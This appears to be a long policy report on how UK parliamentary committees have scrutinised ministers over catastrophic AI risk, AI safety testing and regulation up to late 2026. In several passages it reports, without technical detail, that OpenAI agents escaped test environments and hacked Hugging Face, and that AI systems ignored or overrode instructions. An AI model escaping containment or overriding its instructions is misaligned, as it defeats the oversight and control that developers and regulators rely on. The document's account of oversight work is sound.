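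The committee still supported safety testing and wanted it to be mandatory for high-risk models. According to techUK's *House of Lords inquiry report on LLMs released*, the committee also asked for faster funding of the government's central support teams, powers for some regulators to investigate and punish, a review of legal liability, and common methods of auditing AI systems. The government published its reply in spring 2024, shortly before the election.

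No AI system had caused a catastrophe on that scale by the end of 2026, which is consistent with the committee's forecasts. Its advice about priorities has proved less sound, because near and distant harms often call for the same remedy, whereas the committee assumed that they compete for ministers' attention. For example, a power to hold back models that fail a test could help with both loss of control and the sexualised images that Anneliese Dodds complained about in May 2026.

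### The human rights committee looks for someone who can say no

The Joint Committee on Human Rights began its inquiry in July 2025 to find out whether existing law protects people's rights when organisations use AI. At a hearing that October, Lord Alton, the crossbench peer who then chaired the committee, quoted warnings from Stephen Hawking and Geoffrey Hinton about existential threats (Alton, 2025, *Joint Committee on Human Rights inquiry into artificial intelligence and human rights*).

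The Joint Committee on Human Rights heard from Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist known for arguing that people will be unable to control superintelligence, and from Big Brother Watch and Privacy International, which campaign against surveillance. Another session dealt with building safety measures into each stage of a system's life. The chair explained, in a UK Parliament transcript, that members had heard plenty about dangers and wanted to hear about solutions.

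In October 2025, a witness told UK Parliament that they expected Labour's promised bill to be too narrow to deal properly with systems like ChatGPT. The government had described the bill's scope as "tomorrow's models, not today's". The witness also noted that the government had announced no plans to address the current risks set out in the *International AI Safety Report*, which it had commissioned.

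The committee had questioned Google, Microsoft and Meta by the time Narayan appeared on 25 February 2026. Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer and human rights lawyer, asked him which regulators could block an AI system if someone found a serious risk before deployment.

Narayan's main example was the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which sets conditions for letting a computer make decisions about people without human involvement. A bank that uses AI to reject loan applications has to meet these conditions. The Act limits what the bank may do with a model, but it doesn't allow anyone to stop a developer releasing the model. Narayan said that in most other areas, regulators check afterwards whether a company has complied.

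Chakrabarti compared this with medicines, which need approval before anyone can sell them. Narayan thought AI was "much more similar to, say, the internet" than to medicine. He argued that Britain combined firm enforcement after release with AISI's work before release, which he thought was an appropriate starting point. Near the end of the hearing, Chakrabarti said three regulators had already told the committee that none of them could declare a new AI product unfit for use. Narayan said "Yes" and repeated his point about liability after release and AISI's assessments beforehand.

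The comparison with the internet is fair for a general-purpose tool that millions of people use to write emails, but it works badly for the risks AISI was set up to study. If a model can help someone make a biological weapon, suing the developer afterwards will do little for the victims, and assessing the model beforehand is useful only if somebody can act on the result.

No member at the hearing asked Narayan directly about loss of control or extinction. When Lord Rook asked about international cooperation, Narayan brought up long-term risk himself and welcomed the fact that people were discussing it less. He said the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park had been an "insular, elite conversation" in which about 250 people discussed "super long-term risk". He had just returned from an AI summit in India, which he said some 250,000 people had attended and where governments talked about child safety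 and violence against women and girls. He called this "a very helpful shift". The Lords communications committee had recommended much the same change of emphasis two years earlier.

Narayan also played down how new the technology was, telling Onwurah that its capabilities had advanced a great deal but that it remained an algorithmic method. Onwurah accepted that the technology might not be radically new but said its effects were.

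Narayan offered to write to the committee about a series of points he could not answer on the day, many of them outside his job. Lord Alton ended by complimenting him on his grasp of the subject and said that people "should feel comforted".

The Joint Committee on Human Rights described the law as "patchy and confused" in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published on 14 September after ten public hearings and more than 70 written submissions. It found that several regulators deal with some of the harms, but nobody coordinates them. It also found that developers can pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems, which are often smaller and less able to spot a problem.

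Most of the committee's examples concern non-catastrophic risks, such as software that profiles prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people, software that flags workers for discipline without good reason, and facial recognition cameras in public places. The summary does not mention extinction or superintelligence. When the committee later discusses loss of control, it warns that AI systems can ignore or override instructions and cites the OpenAI incident of July 2026 as evidence, according to Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like*. It also records witnesses' fears about large language models whose behaviour nobody can fully understand or predict.

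*UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the committee made 20 recommendations. The main one is an AI bill that would create a single independent oversight body. Everyone in the supply chain, starting with designers, would have to take reasonable steps to prevent unacceptable risks to human rights, with heavier duties for riskier systems. ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* adds that the new body could set codes of practice and impose sanctions, and that Parliament would ban some uses, such as subliminal techniques.

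For catastrophic risk, the most useful part of the plan is what the new body could do before release. *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, from the Joint Committee on Human Rights, found that regulators cannot test systems beforehand or prevent the release of dangerous ones. The new body could test a system before it reached the market and withdraw it if it was too risky. It could use those powers on a biased recruitment tool or on a model that helps people build weapons, which would threaten the right to life. But a body that oversees AI in every sector will receive thousands of complaints about problems like bias and perhaps one warning about weapons, and its staff would have to be ready for both.

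Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026), lawyers who advise businesses, raise a related objection in *AI & Human Rights*. They call a single regulator for every sector ambitious and say it could lack specialist knowledge, since hospitals and law firms use AI very differently. They also point out that an Act would take time to draft and put into effect, while the harms the committee describes are happening now.

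Alex Sobel, the Labour MP who had taken over from Lord Alton as chair, accused the government of lacking urgency and said that a wait-and-see approach would mean noticing the growing risks too late, as TRT Haber's *İngiliz Parlamentosu’ndan yapay zeka yasası çağrısı* reported. The committee was more hopeful about ministers. It took Narayan's promotion in July as a sign that AI had become more important to the government, and looked forward to working with him.

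### "We cannot stop those models"

The Commons Business and Trade Committee's inquiry was about AI, business and jobs, and did not set out to study catastrophic risk. According to the committee's record, its first session opened with remarks on the race to build advanced AI and Britain's place in it. Three ministers gave evidence at the last session, on 8 July 2026, twelve days before Andy Burnham became prime minister. Only six of the 43 numbered questions at that session were about AI safety, all from the Liberal Democrat Charlie Maynard, but they led to the most revealing exchange with a minister in any of the four inquiries.

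Maynard began with a mistake. He said that because AISI had no legal power to demand models before release, it "is not testing any of these models". In fact it tests many of them by agreement, and Narayan used the opening to give the fullest defence of the voluntary system that any minister has offered. It runs like this in the transcript, the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026):

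1. The aim is for Britain to be about the best place in the world at checking the risks of models before release. Whether it does so by statute is secondary.
2. As far as Narayan knew, no country outside the United States gets access to unreleased models because a law requires it.
3. Britain is nonetheless the only country outside the United States that gets such access to closed models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI.
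4. None of those companies is incorporated or trains its models in Britain, so they cooperate because AISI is good at its job.
5. Anyone who wants to replace this arrangement with a legal duty should therefore show that Britain would not lose what it already has.

This argument is serious because a company based in California could respond to a British law by sending lawyers instead of engineers, or by releasing its models later in Britain than elsewhere. Narayan didn't rule out legislation, and said a statutory footing "at some point might be a helpful improvement". That was already slightly more favourable to legislation than his answer to Onwurah in February.

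Maynard found weaknesses in this argument, though. Voluntary access can be poor. He told Narayan that AISI had been unable to verify how well the safeguards in the final version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 worked, and that it had only interim results for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because testing had been cut short. Narayan disputed that AISI had been unable to evaluate the models, but Maynard had moved on from his first mistake and was now complaining that the tests were incomplete. Narayan offered to send the committee more detail, then described the access he had been defending as a "very tenuous ability".

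He was also more open than in January about which companies took part. Asked whether AISI saw all the models or only some, he said it had evaluated all the recent core frontier models from the three companies he had named. He did not mention Meta or xAI, although the question he had refused to answer in January covered both.

The larger weakness is that a safety system needs more than access. *AI Scenarios 2030*, a government report to which AISI and DSIT had contributed, warned that without government intervention AI could cause "potentially even existential harms". Maynard quoted this warning and asked what a proportionate response would be. Narayan said that this was one scenario among several and had a pretty low probability, but that he took it very seriously because the impact would be so high. He wanted Britain to understand the models deeply, invest in AI on a scale that matched the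 danger, and make society more resilient.

Maynard said that Britain could not stop the models being released. "We cannot stop those models," Narayan agreed, adding that it could not stop capable Chinese models either. People could download many of those freely, and no British law applied to their developers. He thought the country had to move from containing the risks to "understanding, mitigating and adapting". He called these risks "the single most important set of risks for our country".

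Five months earlier, Narayan had been pleased that the world was talking less about long-term risk. He may have been sincere both times, since AI systems improved a good deal in between. But his priorities for the country had not changed much. A few minutes later the chair, Liam Byrne, gave each minister a minute to advise the next prime minister about AI. Narayan talked about national security, making chips in Britain and spreading opportunity. He praised AISI as an example of what the state can do but did not mention loss of control.

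His reasoning about China also has a gap. Stopping an American model could still be useful even though a British ban would not make a similar Chinese model disappear. If the American model is six months ahead, a delay would give hospitals and power companies six months to build the resilience that Narayan wanted.

### From jobs to whistleblowers

By October the committee had been renamed to match the reorganised department and had begun a new inquiry. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) sets out the order of the three panels at the first hearing, on 13 October 2026. Former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic first explained why they had left over safety. Representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind then had to respond to this evidence, and AISI and senior officials appeared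 last. The order was well designed, because the companies could not simply recite a prepared account of their safety procedures. Byrne said afterwards that Parliament could not allow AI companies "freedom to unleash dangers they cannot control".

SCL, a society for technology lawyers, has summarised what the committee learned. The former employees questioned the industry's safety culture. They described commercial pressure and said that contracts and financial arrangements discouraged staff from speaking up. For example, a researcher who criticises an employer in public may lose a valuable shareholding. The companies told MPs that they would not release unsafe models. But each company sets its own threshold for what counts as unsafe and decides whether its own models have met it, and the thresholds differ between companies.

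The committee agreed its report four weeks after the hearing and published it on 18 November, whereas the human rights committee had taken fourteen months. Reporting quickly was useful because AI agents had broken out of test environments that summer and ministers were still deciding what to do. The committee could also draw on its earlier hearings about jobs. It describes the report as the first of a series.

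The printed title is *Guardrails for growth: AI safety and security*, though SCL gives it as *Guardrails for Growth: Making AI Safe*. Both versions reflect the economic case that Byrne and his colleagues made. They calculated from OECD estimates that AI could make the British economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years, and argued that businesses would not adopt it widely unless they trusted it. The business minister Blair McDougall gave this some support at the July hearing, where he told them that firms were using AI widely but not very deeply and that trust was part of the reason. He also said that many firms found the market confusing, a problem that a regulator would do little to solve.

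Most of the report is about ten gaps in Britain's safeguards. The table lists each gap with the committee's proposed remedy, as SCL describes it.

| Gap | What the committee wants |
|---|---|
| 1. Nobody has defined unacceptable harms or risk thresholds | Ministers decide what risks society should accept, using evidence from AISI |
| 2. No legal power to get access to models | Developers of designated high-risk systems must give independent evaluators meaningful access |
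| 3. No independent check on safety claims | A regulator can require one |
| 4. Weak controls on training, testing and use inside the company | The regulator can pause high-risk training and testing |
| 5. No required evidence of safety before release | Mandatory assessments with independent scrutiny, repeated when a system changes materially |
| 6. No duty to report incidents | Mandatory reporting, including of near misses |
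| 7. No power to stop | The regulator can delay or prohibit deployment, or suspend a service |
| 8. Weak safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse | International cooperation on high-risk releases, alongside action at home |
| 9. Unclear liability and redress | Clear responsibility along the supply chain, routes to redress, and criminal offences for harmful misuse |
| 10. Weak protection for whistleblowers | Protected channels for raising concerns |

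On the fourth gap, the committee departs most clearly from regulation at the point of use. It wants safeguards to apply during development, as Lord Hunt and Lord Clement-Jones had been urging ministers in the Lords since January. The agents that escaped in the summer of 2026 did so while companies were still testing them.

The other gaps depend on the first. A regulator could not suspend a service for posing uncontrollable risks until somebody had decided what level of risk is too high. The committee gives that decision to ministers, since they answer to Parliament, and keeps AISI in an advisory role. This is sensible in principle, but it returns the hardest question to ministers, who in March would not tell an MP how their department defined loss of control.

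The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee accepts much of what Narayan said about the limits of British power. It notes that American and Chinese firms develop most of the advanced models, outside the reach of British law, and that Chinese developers are increasingly releasing models that anyone can download. The committee nevertheless wants a power to stop models in Britain and an international convention to deal with the rest, whereas Narayan thought stopping them was unrealistic and wanted Britain to adapt.

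The power to stop a service would work best against a company that sells access to its model over the internet and wants British customers. A regulator could order the company to switch off the service in Britain, and the loss of revenue might persuade it to fix the problem. The power to pause training would have less effect if Narayan is right that none of the three leading companies trains its models in Britain. Neither power would do much against a model that people have already copied onto their own computers. The committee therefore treats irreversible release as a separate gap, and wants Britain to use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek common rules.

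### Where the committees disagree, and which replies are missing

| Committee | View of catastrophic risk | Who should regulate | Government reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commons science committee, August 2023 and May 2024 | One of twelve challenges; AISI could not get some models to test | Existing regulators, with new law if they prove inadequate | To the interim report: November 2023. The final report passed to Labour after the election |
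| Lords communications committee, February 2024 | Real but unlikely soon, and taking up too much attention | Existing regulators, some with stronger powers | Spring 2024 |
| Joint Committee on Human Rights, September 2026 | One danger among many to people's rights | A single new body for all AI | Due 14 November 2026; apparently late |
| Commons business committee, November 2026 | Growing faster than Britain can manage it | A new regulator, separate from AISI | Due 18 January 2027 |

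All four committees were unhappy with leaving safety tests to companies' good will. Even the Lords committee, the most sceptical about catastrophe, wanted some tests to be compulsory. Their agreement is striking because they started from different subjects, had different members, and only one, the human rights committee, was led at the time of its report by an MP who campaigns on AI risk. Narayan replied in July that voluntary access works and a legal duty might spoil it. This is the best answer the government has given to the complaint, but it does not cover what should happen when a test goes badly.

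The two committees that reported in 2026 both want a bill and a regulator, but they have different regulators in mind. The human rights committee wants one body to oversee the whole field, from facial recognition to frontier models, with outright bans on some uses. The business committee concentrates on designated high-risk systems and on powers over training and release. A government that accepted both reports would have to choose between one very broad regulator and two narrower ones. It would also have to decide where AISI fits. The business committee wants to keep AISI separate from the regulator, which partly addresses Narayan's worry because companies would still show their models to scientists rather than to an enforcer. However, the companies would know that the scientists' findings could reach the enforcer.

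The two-month deadline is a convention, and nothing happens automatically when a government misses it. On 17 November, three days after the government's reply to the human rights committee was due, Ludlam and colleagues still described the reply as expected. It appeared to be outstanding at the start of December. The summer reorganisation may be partly to blame.

The government's reply to the business committee is not due until January. The committee has also asked ministers to publish objectives for the G20 presidency within three months, which would be by 18 February 2027, with negotiating priorities, milestones and the names of the ministers responsible. Chris Elmore's written answer about the presidency, published nine days after the report, did not mention milestones or name the ministers responsible.

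## What can members do when an answer is incomplete?

No official at Westminster checks whether ministers' answers are complete. The Speaker can make a minister come to the Commons but takes no responsibility for what the minister says there, and the clerks who check written questions before they go to a department do not check the replies. Members therefore have to notice what an answer leaves out and ask for it themselves.

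Any member can table another question. Committee chairs more often write a letter, because it can contain a list of questions, sets a deadline for the reply and usually appears on parliament's website. The deadline has no legal force, but a minister who misses it risks another letter, bad publicity or an awkward hearing.

### Four questions about Hugging Face

On 4 September 2026 Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to Kanishka Narayan about the OpenAI agents that had escaped their test limits in July and hacked Hugging Face. In her letter, the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked him to reply by 18 September and said she intended to publish it and his response.

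Searches in early December found no reply. Narayan may still have sent one, since committees can take weeks to publish letters. For example, the Treasury Committee wrote to the National Cyber Security Centre about frontier AI models on 25 June (*Correspondence from the Chair to the National Cyber Security Centre*, 2026). The centre replied on 16 July, but the committee did not publish the reply until 2 September (*Correspondence from the National Cyber Security Centre to the Chair*, 2026).

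Ministers and officials did make public statements that bear on Onwurah's questions. Narayan made a written statement about the summer's incidents three days after her letter. He wrote to another committee chair on 23 September and gave a speech at Imperial College London on 12 October, which The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* reports. Senior officials gave evidence to the business committee the day after the speech.

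| What Onwurah asked | Nearest public statement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| How has the government assessed the incident's implications for Britain's AI safety framework? | Narayan described the incidents in September. In October he promised procedures for containing such incidents and supporting the people affected | Partly answered |
| What reporting requirements apply to such incidents, and are they adequate? | None found | Not answered |
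| What has the government discussed with developers about stopping AI from bypassing controls, and how confident is it in their safety tests? | Narayan described talks with developers about AISI's access to unreleased models | Partly answered, with nothing on confidence |
| Are voluntary commitments still sufficient, or is the government considering new legal requirements? | Narayan said that all options were open. Officials said that the government had not decided | Partly answered |

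The question about reporting should have been the easiest to answer, because it was only about whether a legal requirement existed. The business committee answered it in November, when it listed the lack of mandatory incident reporting as one of the ten gaps it had identified. According to SCL, the committee had heard that the existing arrangements were fragmented.

The fullest answer to Onwurah's last question came from a hearing. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee quotes its chair, Liam Byrne, as saying that officials had admitted the government had "still not decided how or when it will act". This is a summary by someone who wanted the government to move faster, but it is more definite than anything Narayan had written in a letter.

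Onwurah's letter also had four questions about Matt Clifford, the prime minister's representative for the 2023 summit. Anthropic had appointed him to a global lobbying role, and he intended to remain chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research, much of it involving AI. Onwurah called this a clear conflict of interest. She asked what assessment the government had made before agreeing to it, and whether any conflict would be too serious to manage by having Clifford recuse himself from particular decisions. The Lords communications committee had raised a similar concern in 2024 about advisers with links to AI companies.

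Narayan did answer another chair promptly that month, replying a week after Byrne wrote to him about AI regulation on 16 September. He confirmed that he had not sent his Cabinet colleagues a letter on the subject the week before, and instead enclosed an article he had published in The Times. He said little about what the government would do, only that it was "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

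### After a hearing or a debate

Witnesses at hearings often escape a difficult question by promising to write. The committee then has to make sure that they do.

At a hearing on 8 July 2026, Onwurah asked Liz Kendall, then the science secretary, about a change to the minutes of a December 2025 meeting of the Science and Technology Facilities Council, which funds physics research. Kendall knew nothing about it, and her most senior official, Emran Mian, said that the accuracy of minutes was a matter for the council's parent body. Onwurah asked whether he had looked into it. He began to talk about updating minutes for accuracy, but she interrupted to say that the change was one of substance. Mian then offered to get the facts and write to her, and Kendall promised "chapter and verse", according to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Work of the Department for Science, Innovation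 and Technology* (2026).

Neither of them gave a date. Onwurah set one, 21 August, in her follow-up letter of 15 July. According to the summary in Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from Chair to Secretary of State for Science and Technology* (2026), she also asked for a breakdown of a £1 billion estimate for a drugs deal with the United States and for evidence that an advertising taskforce set up in 2023 had done anything. Five days after the letter, Andy Burnham abolished the department it was addressed to.

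The science committee scrutinised the department then responsible for AISI. Its letter came a week after Kendall's hearing and, according to that summary, covered physics funding, online advertising and old mobile networks, but not catastrophic AI risk. On the day of the hearing, Narayan told the business committee that Britain could not stop dangerous models from being released. A committee follows up on what its members asked about, and when a department has a wide brief, they have many other subjects to ask about.

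A letter after a debate works in the same way. On 10 March 2026 Onwurah led a debate in Westminster Hall on technological sovereignty, meaning how far Britain depends on foreign technology. Three weeks later Onwurah (2026) sent Narayan the questions that neither his speech nor later written answers had settled, grouped under five numbered headings. Narayan replied on 15 April under the same headings, so readers can easily compare the two letters. The debate had little to do with catastrophic risk, but the method would work well for questions about it.

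She asked ten questions, counting each request as one. On a fairly strict reading, Narayan answered three, partly answered three and did not answer four. He confirmed that Britain does not treat technology companies as sovereign states, said there were no plans for extra central reporting on open standards, and said the government would publish a National Cloud Strategy in July 2026. The last is a commitment that can be checked, and none of the eight written answers on catastrophic risk contains one.

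Narayan did not answer some of Onwurah's less convenient questions. When she asked what minimum AI capability Britain needed, he listed investment programmes. When she asked whether ministers or officials had discussed certain American laws with Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and Palantir, he explained what some of the laws allow but did not say whether any such discussions had taken place. She also asked about foreign-made "CIMs", which she spelled out as common information models, and he answered about cellular information modules.

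Onwurah released the letters, and Computer Weekly reported on them. Publishing such letters gives a minister some reason to answer fully, because a journalist can see what is missing without having followed the debate.

### Promises to write, and remarks that need explaining

In the Lords, a minister who cannot answer an oral question often promises the peer a letter. On 7 July 2025, Lord Effingham asked why Britain had not signed the declaration at the Paris AI summit that February. Baroness Twycross, the minister for gambling and heritage, was answering for the government and said she would write to him.

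She did so 17 days later. Twycross (2025) told him that the government agreed with much of the declaration but objected that it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not deal sufficiently with harder questions about national security. She also wrote that the government was "clear in our ambition to bring forward AI legislation".

Baroness Twycross said she would place a copy in the libraries of both Houses, and parliament puts such deposited papers online. Otherwise, only Lord Effingham would have received her sentence about legislation. Because it is public, another member could have quoted it in December 2025, when Narayan told MPs that the government did not speculate on legislation.

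But a deposited letter is useful only if someone remembers it. In another deposited letter, the UK Government's *FST letter on AI governance*, written the month before the Paris summit, a minister said that the government was committed to supporting AISI, "including through establishing it as a statutory body". The letter was still available thirteen months later, when Narayan told Onwurah that he had seen no reason to reform AISI's design, but nobody at the hearing quoted it to him.

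On 3 February 2026, Lord Leong told peers that the government used a "SPACE framework" for AI. Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative, followed up with a written question, which he has published on his website. He cited the Hansard column containing Lord Leong's remark and asked which publication, document or statement set out the approach, and what the government had done to implement it.

This is a well-designed follow-up question because the department had to name a document, admit that there wasn't one, or visibly avoid the point. The question is much harder to answer with a paragraph about AISI than a request for the government's view of AI safety. If Lord Leong had made a mistake, it also gave the government a chance to correct it, which the Ministerial Code requires ministers to do as soon as they can. Searches did not find the department's answer, so it isn't clear which course it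 took.

In the same way, a member could follow up Lord Leong's claim in that session that AISI tested models against "clear red lines" by asking where the government had published those lines.

### What committees can compel

In a letter of 7 September, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, Byrne (2026) complained to AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, about AISI's response to a meeting request. As part of its inquiry into AI and the workforce, Byrne's committee had asked in July to meet AISI. AISI took almost two months to respond, then offered a date during the party conferences, when parliament was not sitting. Byrne called this "not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament". He asked for a reply by 15 September and copied the letter to Narayan.

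AISI gave evidence on 13 October. The complaint probably helped, though by then the Hugging Face incident had made it difficult for AISI to stay away. De Zoete also wrote to Byrne in September about AISI's access to models. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* quotes the letter, in which he said that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release, but that Anthropic had given nobody outside the United States access to Mythos 5.1. In July, Narayan had defended voluntary testing to the same committee, arguing that Britain had access that no other country outside America had. The committee now had an official letter describing a model that Britain could not access.

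Byrne had to rely on complaining because his committee has weak powers over the government. Commons select committees can send for "persons, papers and records", but this power has large exceptions.

| Who or what the committee wants | Can it insist? |
|---|---|
| A minister or another MP | No. Only the House of Commons can order an MP to attend |
| A peer | No. Peers attend if they choose to |
| A civil servant | Only up to a point. Ministers expect to decide which officials appear, and officials speak for their minister |
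| Papers from a department run by a secretary of state | No. The House itself has to vote for them |
| A person or company in Britain | Yes, by formal summons |
| A person or company abroad | Not in practice, because a summons has no force outside Britain |

The government's guidance for civil servants, known as the Osmotherly rules, also tells them not to reveal the advice they gave ministers. Parliament has never accepted these rules as binding on its committees, but it rarely challenges them. AISI's staff work inside a government department, which helps explain why Byrne copied his complaint to the minister.

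The House can vote to make ministers release papers that a committee cannot obtain. In late 2018 MPs voted to make the government publish its full legal advice on Brexit. Ministers published only a summary, and released the full advice after the House found them in contempt. A similar motion could in theory force ministers to release the loss-of-control scenarios in the government's AI risk register. But it would need a majority of MPs, which a government normally controls, and many members would reasonably hesitate to publish a plan for such an emergency.

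A private person who ignores a summons can also be in contempt, but the Commons has not fined anyone since 1666. In 2019 it admonished Dominic Cummings, a political strategist, for refusing to appear before the culture committee, and a few months later Boris Johnson made him his chief adviser. The same committee had more success in November 2018, when an American software executive visited London with internal Facebook documents that his company had obtained in a lawsuit. He handed them over on the committee's orders. Mark Zuckerberg, who stayed in America, turned down its invitations.

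AI companies have declined some parliamentary hearings and attended others. In February 2025 Google and OpenAI declined to send anyone to a joint session of the science and culture committees on AI and copyright, so Onwurah wrote to them for information instead (Mann, 2025, *SITC Chair writes to Google, OpenAI on AI, copyright*). In October 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta all sent executives to Byrne's hearing on AI safety.

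The hearing put some useful statements on the record. Tom Duff Gordon of OpenAI told MPs that the company had scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't refuse enough" and had not progressed enough with alignment. LBC's *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told* reports that he offered this as proof of how seriously OpenAI took safety. His account also confirmed that the decision had been OpenAI's to make. Anthropic's witness accepted that AI could do real harm by helping people to create biological or chemical weapons. Both men were regional heads of policy, so they were better placed to explain their companies' positions than to answer technical questions about how an agent escapes.

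Anthropic's witness was Lord Booth-Smith, who sits in the House of Lords, so the committee could not have summoned him.

Complaints about how a minister has treated parliament, rather than about policy, can work even when members have no power to compel a response. In June 2025 the science secretary, Peter Kyle, proposed a working group of MPs and peers on AI and copyright. The chairs of three committees objected that it could blur the line between advising ministers and holding them to account, as Beyond the Vote's *Joint letter from the Chairs* (2025) summarises. Kyle did not drop the idea, but within days he apologised for not consulting them and explained that his department, not parliament, would run the group, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2025).

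### Who keeps track of promises?

No one at Westminster keeps a complete list of what ministers have promised, whereas India's parliament has committees to do this. The Commons Procedure Committee monitors how promptly departments answer written questions, but a prompt answer can still omit the information the member wanted.

The Public Accounts Committee, which examines how departments spend money, has the nearest thing to a list of government commitments. The government says whether it accepts each of the committee's recommendations, gives a target date for those it does, and then has to explain any delays. In May 2026 Emran Mian told the committee that his department was revising the dates for five recommendations from a report on the government's own use of AI. Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary* (2026) gives limited resources and a reorganisation as the reasons. The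 new date is September for a framework for buying AI and December for some work on digital leadership. On 14 July he sent another progress letter about one recommendation (Public Accounts Committee, *Letter from the Permanent Secretary*, 2026).

These recommendations were about procurement and old computer systems, but the same approach could be just as useful for AI safety. Members can see when a recommendation with a target date is late, which they can't do with the conditional promises in the written answers, such as legislation "where needed".

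Elsewhere, follow-up depends on whether a chair or an official remembers the promise. Kendall told the science committee on 8 July that the government was launching a big consultation on digital replicas, which are AI copies of people's faces and voices. On 13 October Dame Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the culture committee, asked when it would begin, since the government had scheduled it for the summer. In her letter, the House of Commons' *AI and copyright* (2026), she first had to ask which minister and department were now responsible for AI and copyright, because the July reorganisation had moved officials without making clear who would take over the consultation.

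Bodies outside parliament sometimes follow up with ministers too. In 2023 Lord Evans, who chaired the government's advisory committee on standards in public life, wrote to the AI minister to ask about progress on recommendations his committee had made three years earlier. *AI and Public Standards* says he planned to publish an update later that year.

The business committee has promised to do something similar for AI. When it launched its inquiry in October 2026, it said it would track recommendations and commitments, go back to unanswered questions, and keep the inquiry open after each report. If it does, it will be the first committee to keep a running account of what ministers have said about AI safety. But ministers have so far made few promises precise enough to track.

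### Do governments do what committees recommend?

The best-known attempt to measure this is *Selective Influence*, which Meg Russell and Meghan Benton wrote in 2011 for the Constitution Unit, a research centre at University College London. They took the recommendations of seven Commons committees from 1997 to 2010 and sorted them by how much change each one demanded. They then compared them with the government's replies and looked for evidence of what happened afterwards. They also interviewed people from both the committees and the government.

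Russell and Benton found that governments accepted about 40% of recommendations and implemented a similar proportion. Small requests succeeded more often than large ones, but about a third of the calls for significant policy change also succeeded.

The figures need some care because a committee may recommend something that the minister already planned to do, and a count of successes can't easily separate that from real influence. The figures also depend on judgments about which changes are significant and whether a half-hearted government reply counts as acceptance. The study ended in 2010, when MPs began electing committee chairs, whose selection the party whips had largely controlled until then. Elected chairs may be more willing to annoy ministers, but this could make the government either more or less inclined to accept their recommendations.

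Russell and Benton themselves thought counting missed much of what committees do. Committees also expose bad decisions, make evidence public and change which subjects ministers treat as urgent. Officials told them that the prospect of a hearing affected how departments worked. An official who expects to defend a policy in front of MPs may remove its weakest part before the hearing, and no one outside the department will know. In *Select Committees under Scrutiny*, a 2015 study for the Institute for Government, Hannah White made a related case against relying on such counts.

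No comparable study of recommendations on AI seems to exist. The record so far is worse than Russell and Benton's average, at least on the larger demands about frontier models. The Commons science committee asked for a gap analysis in 2023 and for the names of uncooperative developers in 2024, but ministers had provided neither by early 2026. The Lords communications committee wanted compulsory tests for high-risk models, but testing was still voluntary in November 2026. These few cases were chosen for their importance, and smaller recommendations in the same reports may have done better.

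The timing of a follow-up also matters. The Lords communications committee wrote to the government again after receiving its reply to the committee's report on language models. The science secretary, Michelle Donelan, answered on 16 May 2024, in a letter published by UK Parliament, that the government's approach was balanced and supported innovation. Six days later Rishi Sunak called the election that removed their party from office, and the committee had to start again with new ministers who had not agreed to the earlier answers.

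## Has parliamentary pressure produced legislation?

By the start of December 2026, parliament had passed no law aimed at catastrophic AI risk. Conservative ministers had said Britain would have to legislate on AI eventually, and Labour had promised to do so. Members outside the government had written bills and tried to add emergency powers to a government bill on cyber security, but ministers opposed the most ambitious of these. The new power that ministers cited covered illegal content from chatbots.

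### A promise that lost its date

On 13 December 2023 Greg Clark, who then chaired the Commons science committee, asked the science secretary, Michelle Donelan, whether to expect an AI bill in that session of parliament. "No," she said. She accepted the principle of legislation, telling him that "every nation will eventually have to legislate", but objected to the timing. She said an Act took about a year to pass, the next set of models would arrive within six months, and no country fully understood the risks.

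Clark reminded her that the government had said in its white paper that it expected a law requiring regulators to have due regard to its AI principles, such as safety and fairness. He asked how a single-clause bill to that effect would stifle innovation. Donelan said that regulators already had to obey the law. He asked again what the problem would be, and she eventually said that it would be "very peculiar" to legislate on that one point and leave out the rest. The transcript from the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee shows that Clark returned to the subject until he had established that ministers had put aside a small bill they had described in favour of a larger one whose contents and date they had not specified.

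Labour's manifesto the following summer was more definite, promising "binding regulation" on the handful of companies building the most powerful models. In the King's Speech of July 2024, the new government promised only to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" to place requirements on those developers. It could keep that weaker promise without passing a law, as long as it kept trying. Lord Holmes of Richmond quotes the line in Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King's Speech*.

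Peter Kyle, the science secretary, said that November that he would bring in the law within the next year. His statement was close to a checkable commitment because it named an action and a deadline. According to Jackson (2025), in *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill*, one of the law's main purposes was to make companies keep their voluntary agreements to submit frontier models for testing before release. In a written answer of 15 January 2025, published by UK Parliament, the government still promised "new, binding requirements" and a permanent footing for the testing institute.

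Dame Chi Onwurah, Clark's successor as chair, had understood that the bill was coming soon, but by March 2025 she doubted it. Her committee had asked the science minister, Patrick Vallance, whether the lack of a bill was a response to attacks on European regulation by J.D. Vance, the American vice-president, and Elon Musk. Anonymous Labour sources had told The Guardian that ministers were delaying the bill to please the Trump administration. Jackson reports that the department said the government was "clear in its ambition" to legislate and would hold a public consultation "in due course". Baroness Twycross used nearly the same words about ambition in her letter to Lord Effingham that July.

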